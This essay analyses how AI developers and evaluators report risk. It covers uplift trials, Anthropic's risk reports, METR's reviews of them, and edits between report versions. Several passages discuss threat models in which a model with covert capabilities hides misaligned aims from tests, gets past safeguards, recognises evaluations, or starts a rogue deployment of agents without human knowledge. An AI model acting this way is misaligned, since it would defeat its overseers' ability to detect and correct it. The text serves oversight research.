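Anthropic set two thresholds for the ratio of the model-assisted group's score to the internet-only group's. It considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less and thought a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The lower threshold works like a noninferiority margin, which makes the result easier to interpret than OpenAI's or RAND's. The upper threshold was unreachable because the internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also unreachable, since the largest possible difference was 75.

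A noninferiority test compares the margin with the upper end of the confidence interval, not the average. Anthropic reported ± figures without explaining in the accompanying text what they represent. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and from about 0.9 to 3.0 for Sonnet 4. If they are standard deviations among nine people, the ranges narrow to about 1.7 to 3.7 and 1.1 to 2.5.

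On both readings, the range for Opus 4 extends past the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic called the 2.53 result, which was below the threshold, "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out" the need for stricter safeguards, and a coder would not mark that conclusion as spin. The company also concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for those safeguards, which the trial supports only if the ± figures are standard deviations. A coder would mark the undefined ± figures as a facilitator of spin, though Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4 and disclosed that the trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable.

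Anthropic made the uplift sound more impressive outside the system card. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models. The system card gives no significance test for the trial, and the figure for the earlier model came from a previous round. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports "much higher scores" and far fewer critical failures with Claude. The text omits that every participant still had at least one critical failure, though a chart covers the failures. This is a mild case of omitted failures, and it overstates how much the model helped.

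The same article reports a null result well. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no evidence of uplift. It gave the sample size and wrote that the pilot "did not provide strong evidence one way or another". Because all eight did well, Anthropic also suggested, a little more boldly, that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought, but it noted that the tasks were basic.

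### The Active Site laboratory trial

The tasks were much harder in a later trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work in the summer of 2025. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each novice was in. The team preregistered completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome.

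Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them, whose median forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. Hong and colleagues report that, at the internet-only group's actual success rate, their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and they call it underpowered.

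The result is more informative in percentage points. The difference was −1.4 points, with an interval of very roughly −10 to +7. The interval excludes the 15-point gap between the forecasters' two medians. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors also used 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. With a 15-point margin, the trial would have passed a noninferiority test, but nobody set that margin in advance. The evidence supports a claim of no large rise in the share of novices who finish, but not a claim of no effect.

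In the secondary outcomes, by contrast, success was higher with models on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was significant. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). These tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05 for the second comparison. After seeing the results, the team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

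Active Site published a summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the trial received some press coverage, including Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The table classifies how each document described the result.

| Document | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, abstract | Models "did not substantially increase" completion | Facilitator: "substantially" has no definition, and the primary outcome has no interval |
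| Paper, abstract | Models "were associated with a modest performance benefit" | Selective outcomes, mild: overstates a benefit whose interval includes zero benefit |
| Paper, discussion | Models "did improve cell culture performance" | Favourable subgroup: the success rate differed significantly only among regular attenders |
| Active Site's summary | "some confidence there was not a large effect" | None |
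| METR's post | No "significant effect on end-to-end success" | None |
| Quantum Zeitgeist's headline | "69% Cell Culture Success" | Selective outcomes: leaves out the primary outcome and the 55% who succeeded without models |

The code assigned to the paper's discussion section is debatable. Across all participants, those with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than those without (p = 0.02), which also suggests a benefit. But this was one of several exploratory comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests.

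Active Site's summary has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. Directly after the primary result, it gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift, which comes from the later pooled model and is much narrower than the trial's own interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The summary also presents greater success at 16 of 17 steps as a positive trend. Anyone who reaches a late step in a task has usually completed the earlier ones, so the steps are not independent evidence.

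The paper's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members might have preferred a finding that AI gave no help. Yet the paper's wording more often leans towards a benefit, as in ordinary medical spin. Hong and colleagues also disclosed that they lowered the threshold for success on one task after the study ended, but before they knew which participants had used models. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst-case risk. One reason, according to METR's post, is that people may learn to use the models better than these participants did. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image.

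*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based trial published the same month, found a much larger effect. Access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are ratios of odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Going from 5% to 17% makes someone about 3.4 times as accurate, which is still a large effect but smaller than the paper's wording claims.

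In a one-sentence summary on the website of Scale AI's research lab, Zhang and colleagues write that models "significantly empower novices" to outperform people with only the internet, and even experts. They do not mention the one benchmark on which novices with models scored slightly lower (0.534 compared with 0.582). Their results do not contradict Active Site's, because their trial tested how well novices answered questions on a computer, while Active Site's tested whether they could complete laboratory work. A coder would mark a claim as going beyond the tasks tested if someone cited Zhang and colleagues' trial to show that AI makes novices dangerous, or Active Site's to show that it doesn't.

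## Company risk reports and their outside reviews

In a risk report, a developer combines results from uplift trials and other tests with staff opinion and judgments about its own safeguards, then reduces it all to a rating such as "very low". The developer can therefore mislead readers by combining the evidence badly, even if it describes each piece accurately. Anthropic's reports are the easiest to examine because METR has publicly reviewed several of them.

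### From sub-claims to a rating

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company based its rating for misalignment on eight numbered claims. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Four of the claims give the outline of the argument:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
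- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will probably cause little harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour in general, is very unlikely.
- If a model does have such hidden misalignment, Anthropic's safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Multiplying the chance that a model is misaligned by the chance that the safeguards fail is a valid way to combine these claims only if the two are independent. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the argument, the claim about covert capabilities supports the others. A model that can act unnoticed could also hide its aims during Anthropic's tests and get past the safeguards.

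Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. Without them, the chance of hidden misalignment is 2%, and the safeguards against it fail 10% of the time. With them, the figures rise to 20% and 90%. The chance that a misaligned model gets past the safeguards is then

0.95 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 1.1%

Multiplying the average chance of hidden misalignment (2.9%) by the average chance that the safeguards fail (14%) would give only 0.4%. More than four fifths of the 1.1% comes from the unlikely case in which the model has covert capabilities, so a small error in that one claim can change the rating.

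Anthropic acknowledges the weakness. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some misalignment appears only in certain situations and may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

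The February 2026 report made a simpler argument about the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by doing research on its own. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, reasoning that a model that could not automate AI research would not automate weapons research either. It concluded that the risk was very low.

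### How METR grades a report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, picks out the main claims in Anthropic's report and grades each on three dimensions. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic's confidence fits the evidence. Agreement is whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, either in the report or elsewhere.

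| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
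| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepted Anthropic's premise and its conclusion but was unsure that the conclusion followed from the premise. It thought AI research was probably a good early proxy, but Anthropic had given no argument for this. METR also objected that a model could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Rule-out claims about weapons can fail in the same way.

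METR found no critical issues in Anthropic's report, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's own argument was nearly sound. METR calls an issue "significant" if the issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the report's key conclusion. METR agreed with that conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It says that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical.

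### The survey of 16 staff

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

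An employee who thought the model had a 40% chance of passing this threshold had to choose the same answer as one who thought it had a 0.1% chance. If staff gave a harmless model a 1% chance and a worrying one a 30% chance, they would all choose the lowest answer for both, and the survey results would be the same. METR considered the sample size a minor issue and the answer options a significant one. That seems right, because even 1,600 answers on this scale could not show that the chance was below 1%.

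Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model "upon reflection". The company wrote in its risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but a missing answer does not count as a "no". METR suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue with the information provided. A coder would mark the sentence as spin that understates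 what the model might be able to do, though Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the five initial answers in the system card.

Contacting only those five was also a problem, even if every conversation was fair, because it could correct mistaken alarming answers but not mistaken reassuring ones. METR added that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure in this case.

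METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level at stake, and the opening line told staff that their answers would help to rule it "out or in". The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead staff to rate the model lower, but accepted that telling them the survey's purpose was not improper. More seriously, its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that staff could judge such questions well at all.

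METR recommended using neutral wording, enlarging the sample, and either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked Anthropic to say how long each participant had used the model and to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and describe the software improvements as "modest", a word that the survey used and the report left out. That version therefore omits both criticisms and grades the information as sufficient. METR recommends the original version, which describes the report as METR received it. Someone who read only the updated review and skipped its footnotes and appendix could miss that the report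 had miscounted its main piece of evidence.

### Correct ratings from weak arguments

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic's private information about its model use and the model's mistakes also helped, but was not enough by itself.

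A developer whose model is harmless can reach the right risk rating by almost any method, so a correct rating is little evidence that the method would detect a dangerous model. This matters because Anthropic will have to judge later models too. An engineer might ask 16 colleagues whether a bridge is more likely than not to collapse, and all of them might correctly say no. If the next bridge has a 20% chance of collapse, asking the same question will not reveal it, since "no" would still be correct.

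The outside evidence also came late, because months of public use could be observed only after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. Public use also can't provide evidence about models a company keeps for its own staff, such as the unreleased Model 2 in the August report.

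METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had followed the same pattern in March. METR accepted a "very low" rating for the risk of Opus 4.6 undermining its users or developer, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also gave weight to the model's first weeks in public use.

An argument can also rest on a false premise without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not known about the gap when it wrote the February report, and it later revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. METR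 could not have caught the mistake because it had not reviewed the sections on those weapons.

### The August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It rated the risk from automated research "low", but was less confident than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished stronger models from weaker ones.

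METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

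METR's agreement with the rating could soon be out of date, which a reader who sees only that METR agreed would miss. If a model is safe only because it lacks some ability, each improvement weakens the argument that it is safe. An argument based on well-tested safeguards might still hold after several new models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

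Much of the doubt concerned Anthropic's statement in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

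The public sentence was not false, because it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out an uncertainty that Anthropic had written down in private. The omission made the threshold look further away. A coder with both versions would mark the sentence as an understatement, while one with only the public version could note at most that the estimate had no range.

METR estimated the speed of progress separately in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this:

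| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and hiring and other causes for the rest. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two. These estimates are for October, not July, but they show why METR said "plausible" rather than claiming that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

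The assessment also somewhat supports METR's doubts about surveys. In informal polls of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The polls and METR's estimate measure different things, because an employee can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

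### What Anthropic could withhold

Anthropic gave METR more access over the year and gave up its power to block publication, but it also removed more of METR's findings.

| METR publication | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | A private supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
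| 5 November 2026, assessment of acceleration | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company has little to redact from a review if the reviewers saw few of its secrets, so neither the number of redactions nor the amount of access is a good measure of openness by itself. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what was redacted.

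Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa quotes a similar defence from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. Keeping such information from competitors is a good reason to withhold estimates of algorithmic progress, some of which METR had to leave out, but a poor one for the August report's wording on the factor of two, because admitting that a figure might exceed two would not help a competitor train a model.

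Commentators disagree about whether a trusted reviewer can make up for missing evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, but that it can let evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. The researcher Ajeya Cotra objects that there are no settled methods to audit against yet, and argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

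Cotra's point seems strong for now. METR's team was not unanimous about how fast Anthropic was progressing, whereas two accountants who apply the same rules to the same books should reach similar totals. METR also said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### METR's independence

The most forceful critic is SE Gyges, a newsletter writer. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

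METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits being unable to prove it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. The $10 million grant that Gyges describes would be about a seventh of that total, if it is included.

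METR's own disclosures are better evidence of a problem than Gyges's suspicions. METR said that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its decisions about its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies in early 2026. It set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stood by its conclusions. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny also cites METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

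METR's defenders can point to the criticisms of Anthropic that it published. It said that Anthropic's main evidence in February was inadequate and that the company had miscounted a survey answer, at a time when Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. In November it said that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said it had not reached. Gyges wrote in September and could not take the two autumn reviews into account.

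But METR has agreed with all five of Anthropic's overall ratings, beginning in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The ratings may all have been right, or a reviewer in METR's position may feel free to criticise an argument but not to reject a rating. The reviews fit both explanations, and only a case in which the evidence clearly contradicted a company's rating would show which is right.

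### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun doing this with METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require some redactions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

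The team that assessed acceleration had better access than the October reviewers of the misalignment section, who had only the written report. It spent eleven weeks with internal data and could question the researchers. The right to publish also matters, because a company with a veto can suppress an unfavorable review without anyone learning that it existed.

The comparison with bank supervisors is weaker, because a supervisor works for a government and the bank can't dismiss it. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything", and called its early work with GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. METR's powers have grown since then, but they still depend on an agreement with the company under review. Midway through the November assessment, for instance, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power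 between safety and improving its models. METR had reached no conclusion on this and could not require Anthropic to go through with the check.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and free tokens is not fully independent operationally, though any on-site inspection has to use the company's premises. Dependence on continued access is more serious, because that access is valuable to METR and Anthropic can withdraw it.

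Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. Repeatable tests would address part of Cotra's objection, because another organisation could run them to check the results.

An outside review does not oblige a company to change its plans. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic will honour its thresholds when its models reach them, and notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of the August report.

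### Reviews of other developers

METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of a comparable report by another developer. METR has also reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test its gpt-oss models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. This work on OpenAI's systems can reveal flaws in a model or a safeguard, but it does not assess a written argument claim by claim.

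Anthropic's risk arguments have drawn the most published criticism mostly because Anthropic writes them down and lets METR criticise them, so the number of criticisms doesn't show that its arguments are the weakest in the industry. If a company never publishes a survey of its staff, outsiders can't find errors in how it counted the answers. They also can't tell whether its private reasoning is better than Anthropic's or much worse.

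The *Frontier Risk Report* comes closest to a common review, since METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the published report.

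METR's review can't show which company argues more honestly, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. Each company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. Readers can't tell whether any did, and if one did, the four that stayed may have had less to hide. Medical research has a similar problem when trials with disappointing results go unpublished.

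## What changes between one version of a report and the next

Authors often revise a capability report after publishing it, and comparing the versions can show which claims they were unwilling to defend. If a company deletes the word "expert" from a summary but leaves every score unchanged, it has probably accepted that the scores did not support the word. Comparing versions also gives some evidence on whether criticism works when it comes from outsiders such as journal reviewers or the evaluator METR.

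### Comparing two versions of a claim

The coder lists the claims in the earlier version, then looks in the later one for the sentence that makes the same point, even if the authors have moved or reworded it. Each claim gets one or more of these codes:

- **Strengthened:** the later version asserts more, or drops a condition.
- **Weakened:** it asserts less, such as a smaller effect.
- **Qualified:** it adds a condition, a limit or an expression of uncertainty.
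- **Removed:** the claim has no counterpart in the later version.
- **Unchanged:** any rewording leaves the meaning as it was.

The coder lists new claims separately and records whether the data behind each claim changed. Strength here means how much evidence a claim needs, not how capable it makes the model sound. For example, a developer that replaces "gives novices no help" with "gave novices no large advantage in our trial" has weakened and qualified its claim, even though the new wording makes the model look more dangerous.

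Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model used earlier to illustrate the spin categories, publishes a sentence and later revises it:

The first version of the report states that Heron outperforms professional translators on legal documents, while the second states that Heron performs as well as professional translators on short French contracts.

The coder marks the claim as weakened, because it changed from "outperforms" to "as well as", and as qualified, because it now covers only one kind of document. The data also changed. Both tests used short French contracts, but graders preferred Heron's translation for 18 of 30 contracts (60%) in the first test and 66 of 120 (55%) in the second. The 95% confidence intervals are about 42% to 78% and 46% to 64%. Both include 50%, so "outperforms" was an overstatement from the start. The new wording is reasonable, because the second test makes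 it unlikely that graders prefer the human translators by a wide margin.

The table shows why the two records have to be separate. From the wording alone, the coder might have thought the revision was a response to worse results.

| Wording | Evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Unchanged | The authors accept that they overstated the result |
| Weaker | Weaker | The authors adjusted the claim to fit new results |
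| Unchanged | Weaker | The authors kept a claim that now has less support |
| Unchanged | Stronger | The authors may have made the claim before they had the evidence |
| Stronger | Unchanged | The authors may have added spin |

These explanations are only presumptions. An editor may cut a perfectly good claim to save space.

### Preprints and journal articles in medicine

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 pairs of preprints and journal articles from biology and medicine, all published by the end of April 2020. Four annotators marked each meaningful change in the abstracts and recorded its location, its type and how much it altered a main conclusion.

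Between versions, 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others had major changes to a conclusion. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes, and one abstract contradicted its earlier version. Most of the smaller changes neither strengthened nor softened the conclusion, and many abstracts became stronger in one place and weaker in another.

Brierley and colleagues also measured the changes with software that compares text, but the amount of editing was a poor indicator of how much the meaning had changed. Some authors had rearranged an abstract heavily without altering its conclusions, while others had made a major change with very few edits. Software can find the edits between two system cards, but a person still has to read them to judge whether the claims have changed.

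How often conclusions change depends on what researchers count as a change. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found some substantial difference in 65 of 119 pairs of preprints and journal articles, but a changed conclusion in only two. In one, a trial first reported as a failure was reported as a success after the authors changed their statistical method. In the other, the authors withdrew a positive preprint because of errors in the analysis, and the journal article reported a negative result. The team counted a conclusion as changed only if it switched between finding a benefit and finding none, so a revision from "is effective" to "may be effective" would not have counted.

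*Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* similarly found the same interpretation in 96.2% of 547 pairs. By contrast, *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* reports that *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) found significant changes to results and abstract conclusions in 55% of 66 pairs.

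Few of these studies looked for spin itself. Bero, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) did, in *Cross-sectional study of preprints and final journal publications from COVID-19 studies*, which covered 67 studies of treatment or prevention. They found spin in 28 preprints and 25 journal articles, a net fall of 4.5 percentage points. Five studies had it only in the preprint and two only in the article. The formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for two versions of the same study, and it gives a 95% confidence interval from a 12-point fall to a 3-point rise. The sample was therefore too small to show whether spin falls between preprint and article, but spin often survived, since 23 of the 28 preprints with spin led to articles that also had it. Brierley's team cites another comparison of COVID-19 trials that found more spin in the preprints.

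### Peer review as a remedy

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of peer review. Authors also respond to colleagues and collect more data, and some post a preprint only after a journal has reviewed or rejected it. Studies of reviewers' comments provide more direct evidence of that effect.

Reviewers at a group of BioMed Central medical journals found at least one example of spin in 70 of 128 manuscripts on non-randomised studies, and authors completely deleted two thirds of the examples. But the reviewers missed spin in the conclusions of 97 abstracts. They also asked for changes that would add spin to 19 manuscripts, and authors complied in 11 cases.

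The closest medical parallel to an outside review of a risk report comes from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder. PCORI must publish a final report on every project it funds, so its reviewers can demand changes but can't reject a report. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) found that reviewers or editors had identified spin in 55 of 64 reports. The funded researchers revised 38 of the 55 in response and satisfactorily defended another nine.

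That is a good response rate, but "reduces spin" slightly overstates what the study measured. The assessors checked whether authors responded to the comments, not whether the final reports were free of spin. They also accepted partial corrections. In one case, a reviewer wanted a limitation in the abstract, and the authors added it only to the discussion, where fewer people would read it.

PCORI's reviews had no visible effect on what the same researchers published elsewhere. Where a comment about spin applied to a related journal article, the same spin appeared in 63% of articles accepted before the review and 58% of those accepted after it. An AI developer could likewise correct its system card and leave the original claim in the launch post.

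Telling people to look for spin may not be enough either. In a randomised trial, *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* found no significant effect from an editorial intervention aimed at abstract conclusions. The word "unsuccessful" should be read as cautiously as a null result in an uplift trial, because a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect.

Journals also improve the published record by rejecting weak studies. In Bai's sample, trials with a low risk of bias reached a journal at about three times the rate of those with a high risk. Reviewers could not reject a system card, because the developer can publish it without their approval. Review would probably still remove some overstated claims, particularly if reviewers checked the summary again after the developer revised the body.

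### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

Developers rarely submit reports on their main models to a journal. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek posted the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, on 22 January 2025. On 17 September, *Nature* published the reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), along with the reviewers' reports.

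The work covers two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without first giving the model worked examples to learn from. R1 went through additional training stages that made its answers easier to read.

| Item | January 2025 preprint | September 2025 article | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs" | "incentivizes reasoning in LLMs" | Slightly strengthened: an aim became an assertion |
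| Main comparison in the abstract | R1 is comparable to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks | The model beats counterparts trained on human demonstrations | First claim removed, second added |
| R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition | 71.0% | 77.9% | Data changed |
| R1 on the same competition | 79.8% | 79.8% | Data unchanged |
| Cost of training R1 | Not stated | $294,000, excluding the base model | Disclosure added |

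DeepSeek may have changed the comparison without losing confidence in the first claim. At launch, it was natural to compare R1 with a competitor's product. The article's question, whether reinforcement learning works better than imitating people, is more scientific. It is also easier to answer fairly, because DeepSeek could control how it trained its own models but not how OpenAI trained o1.

Reviewers objected to language that made the model sound like a person. Scientific American reports that the team responded by reducing such language and clarifying technical details, such as the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The revised article still describes an "aha moment" during training, but it links the phrase to a measurable change, a sudden increase in how often the model wrote "wait", so a coder would mark the claim as qualified.

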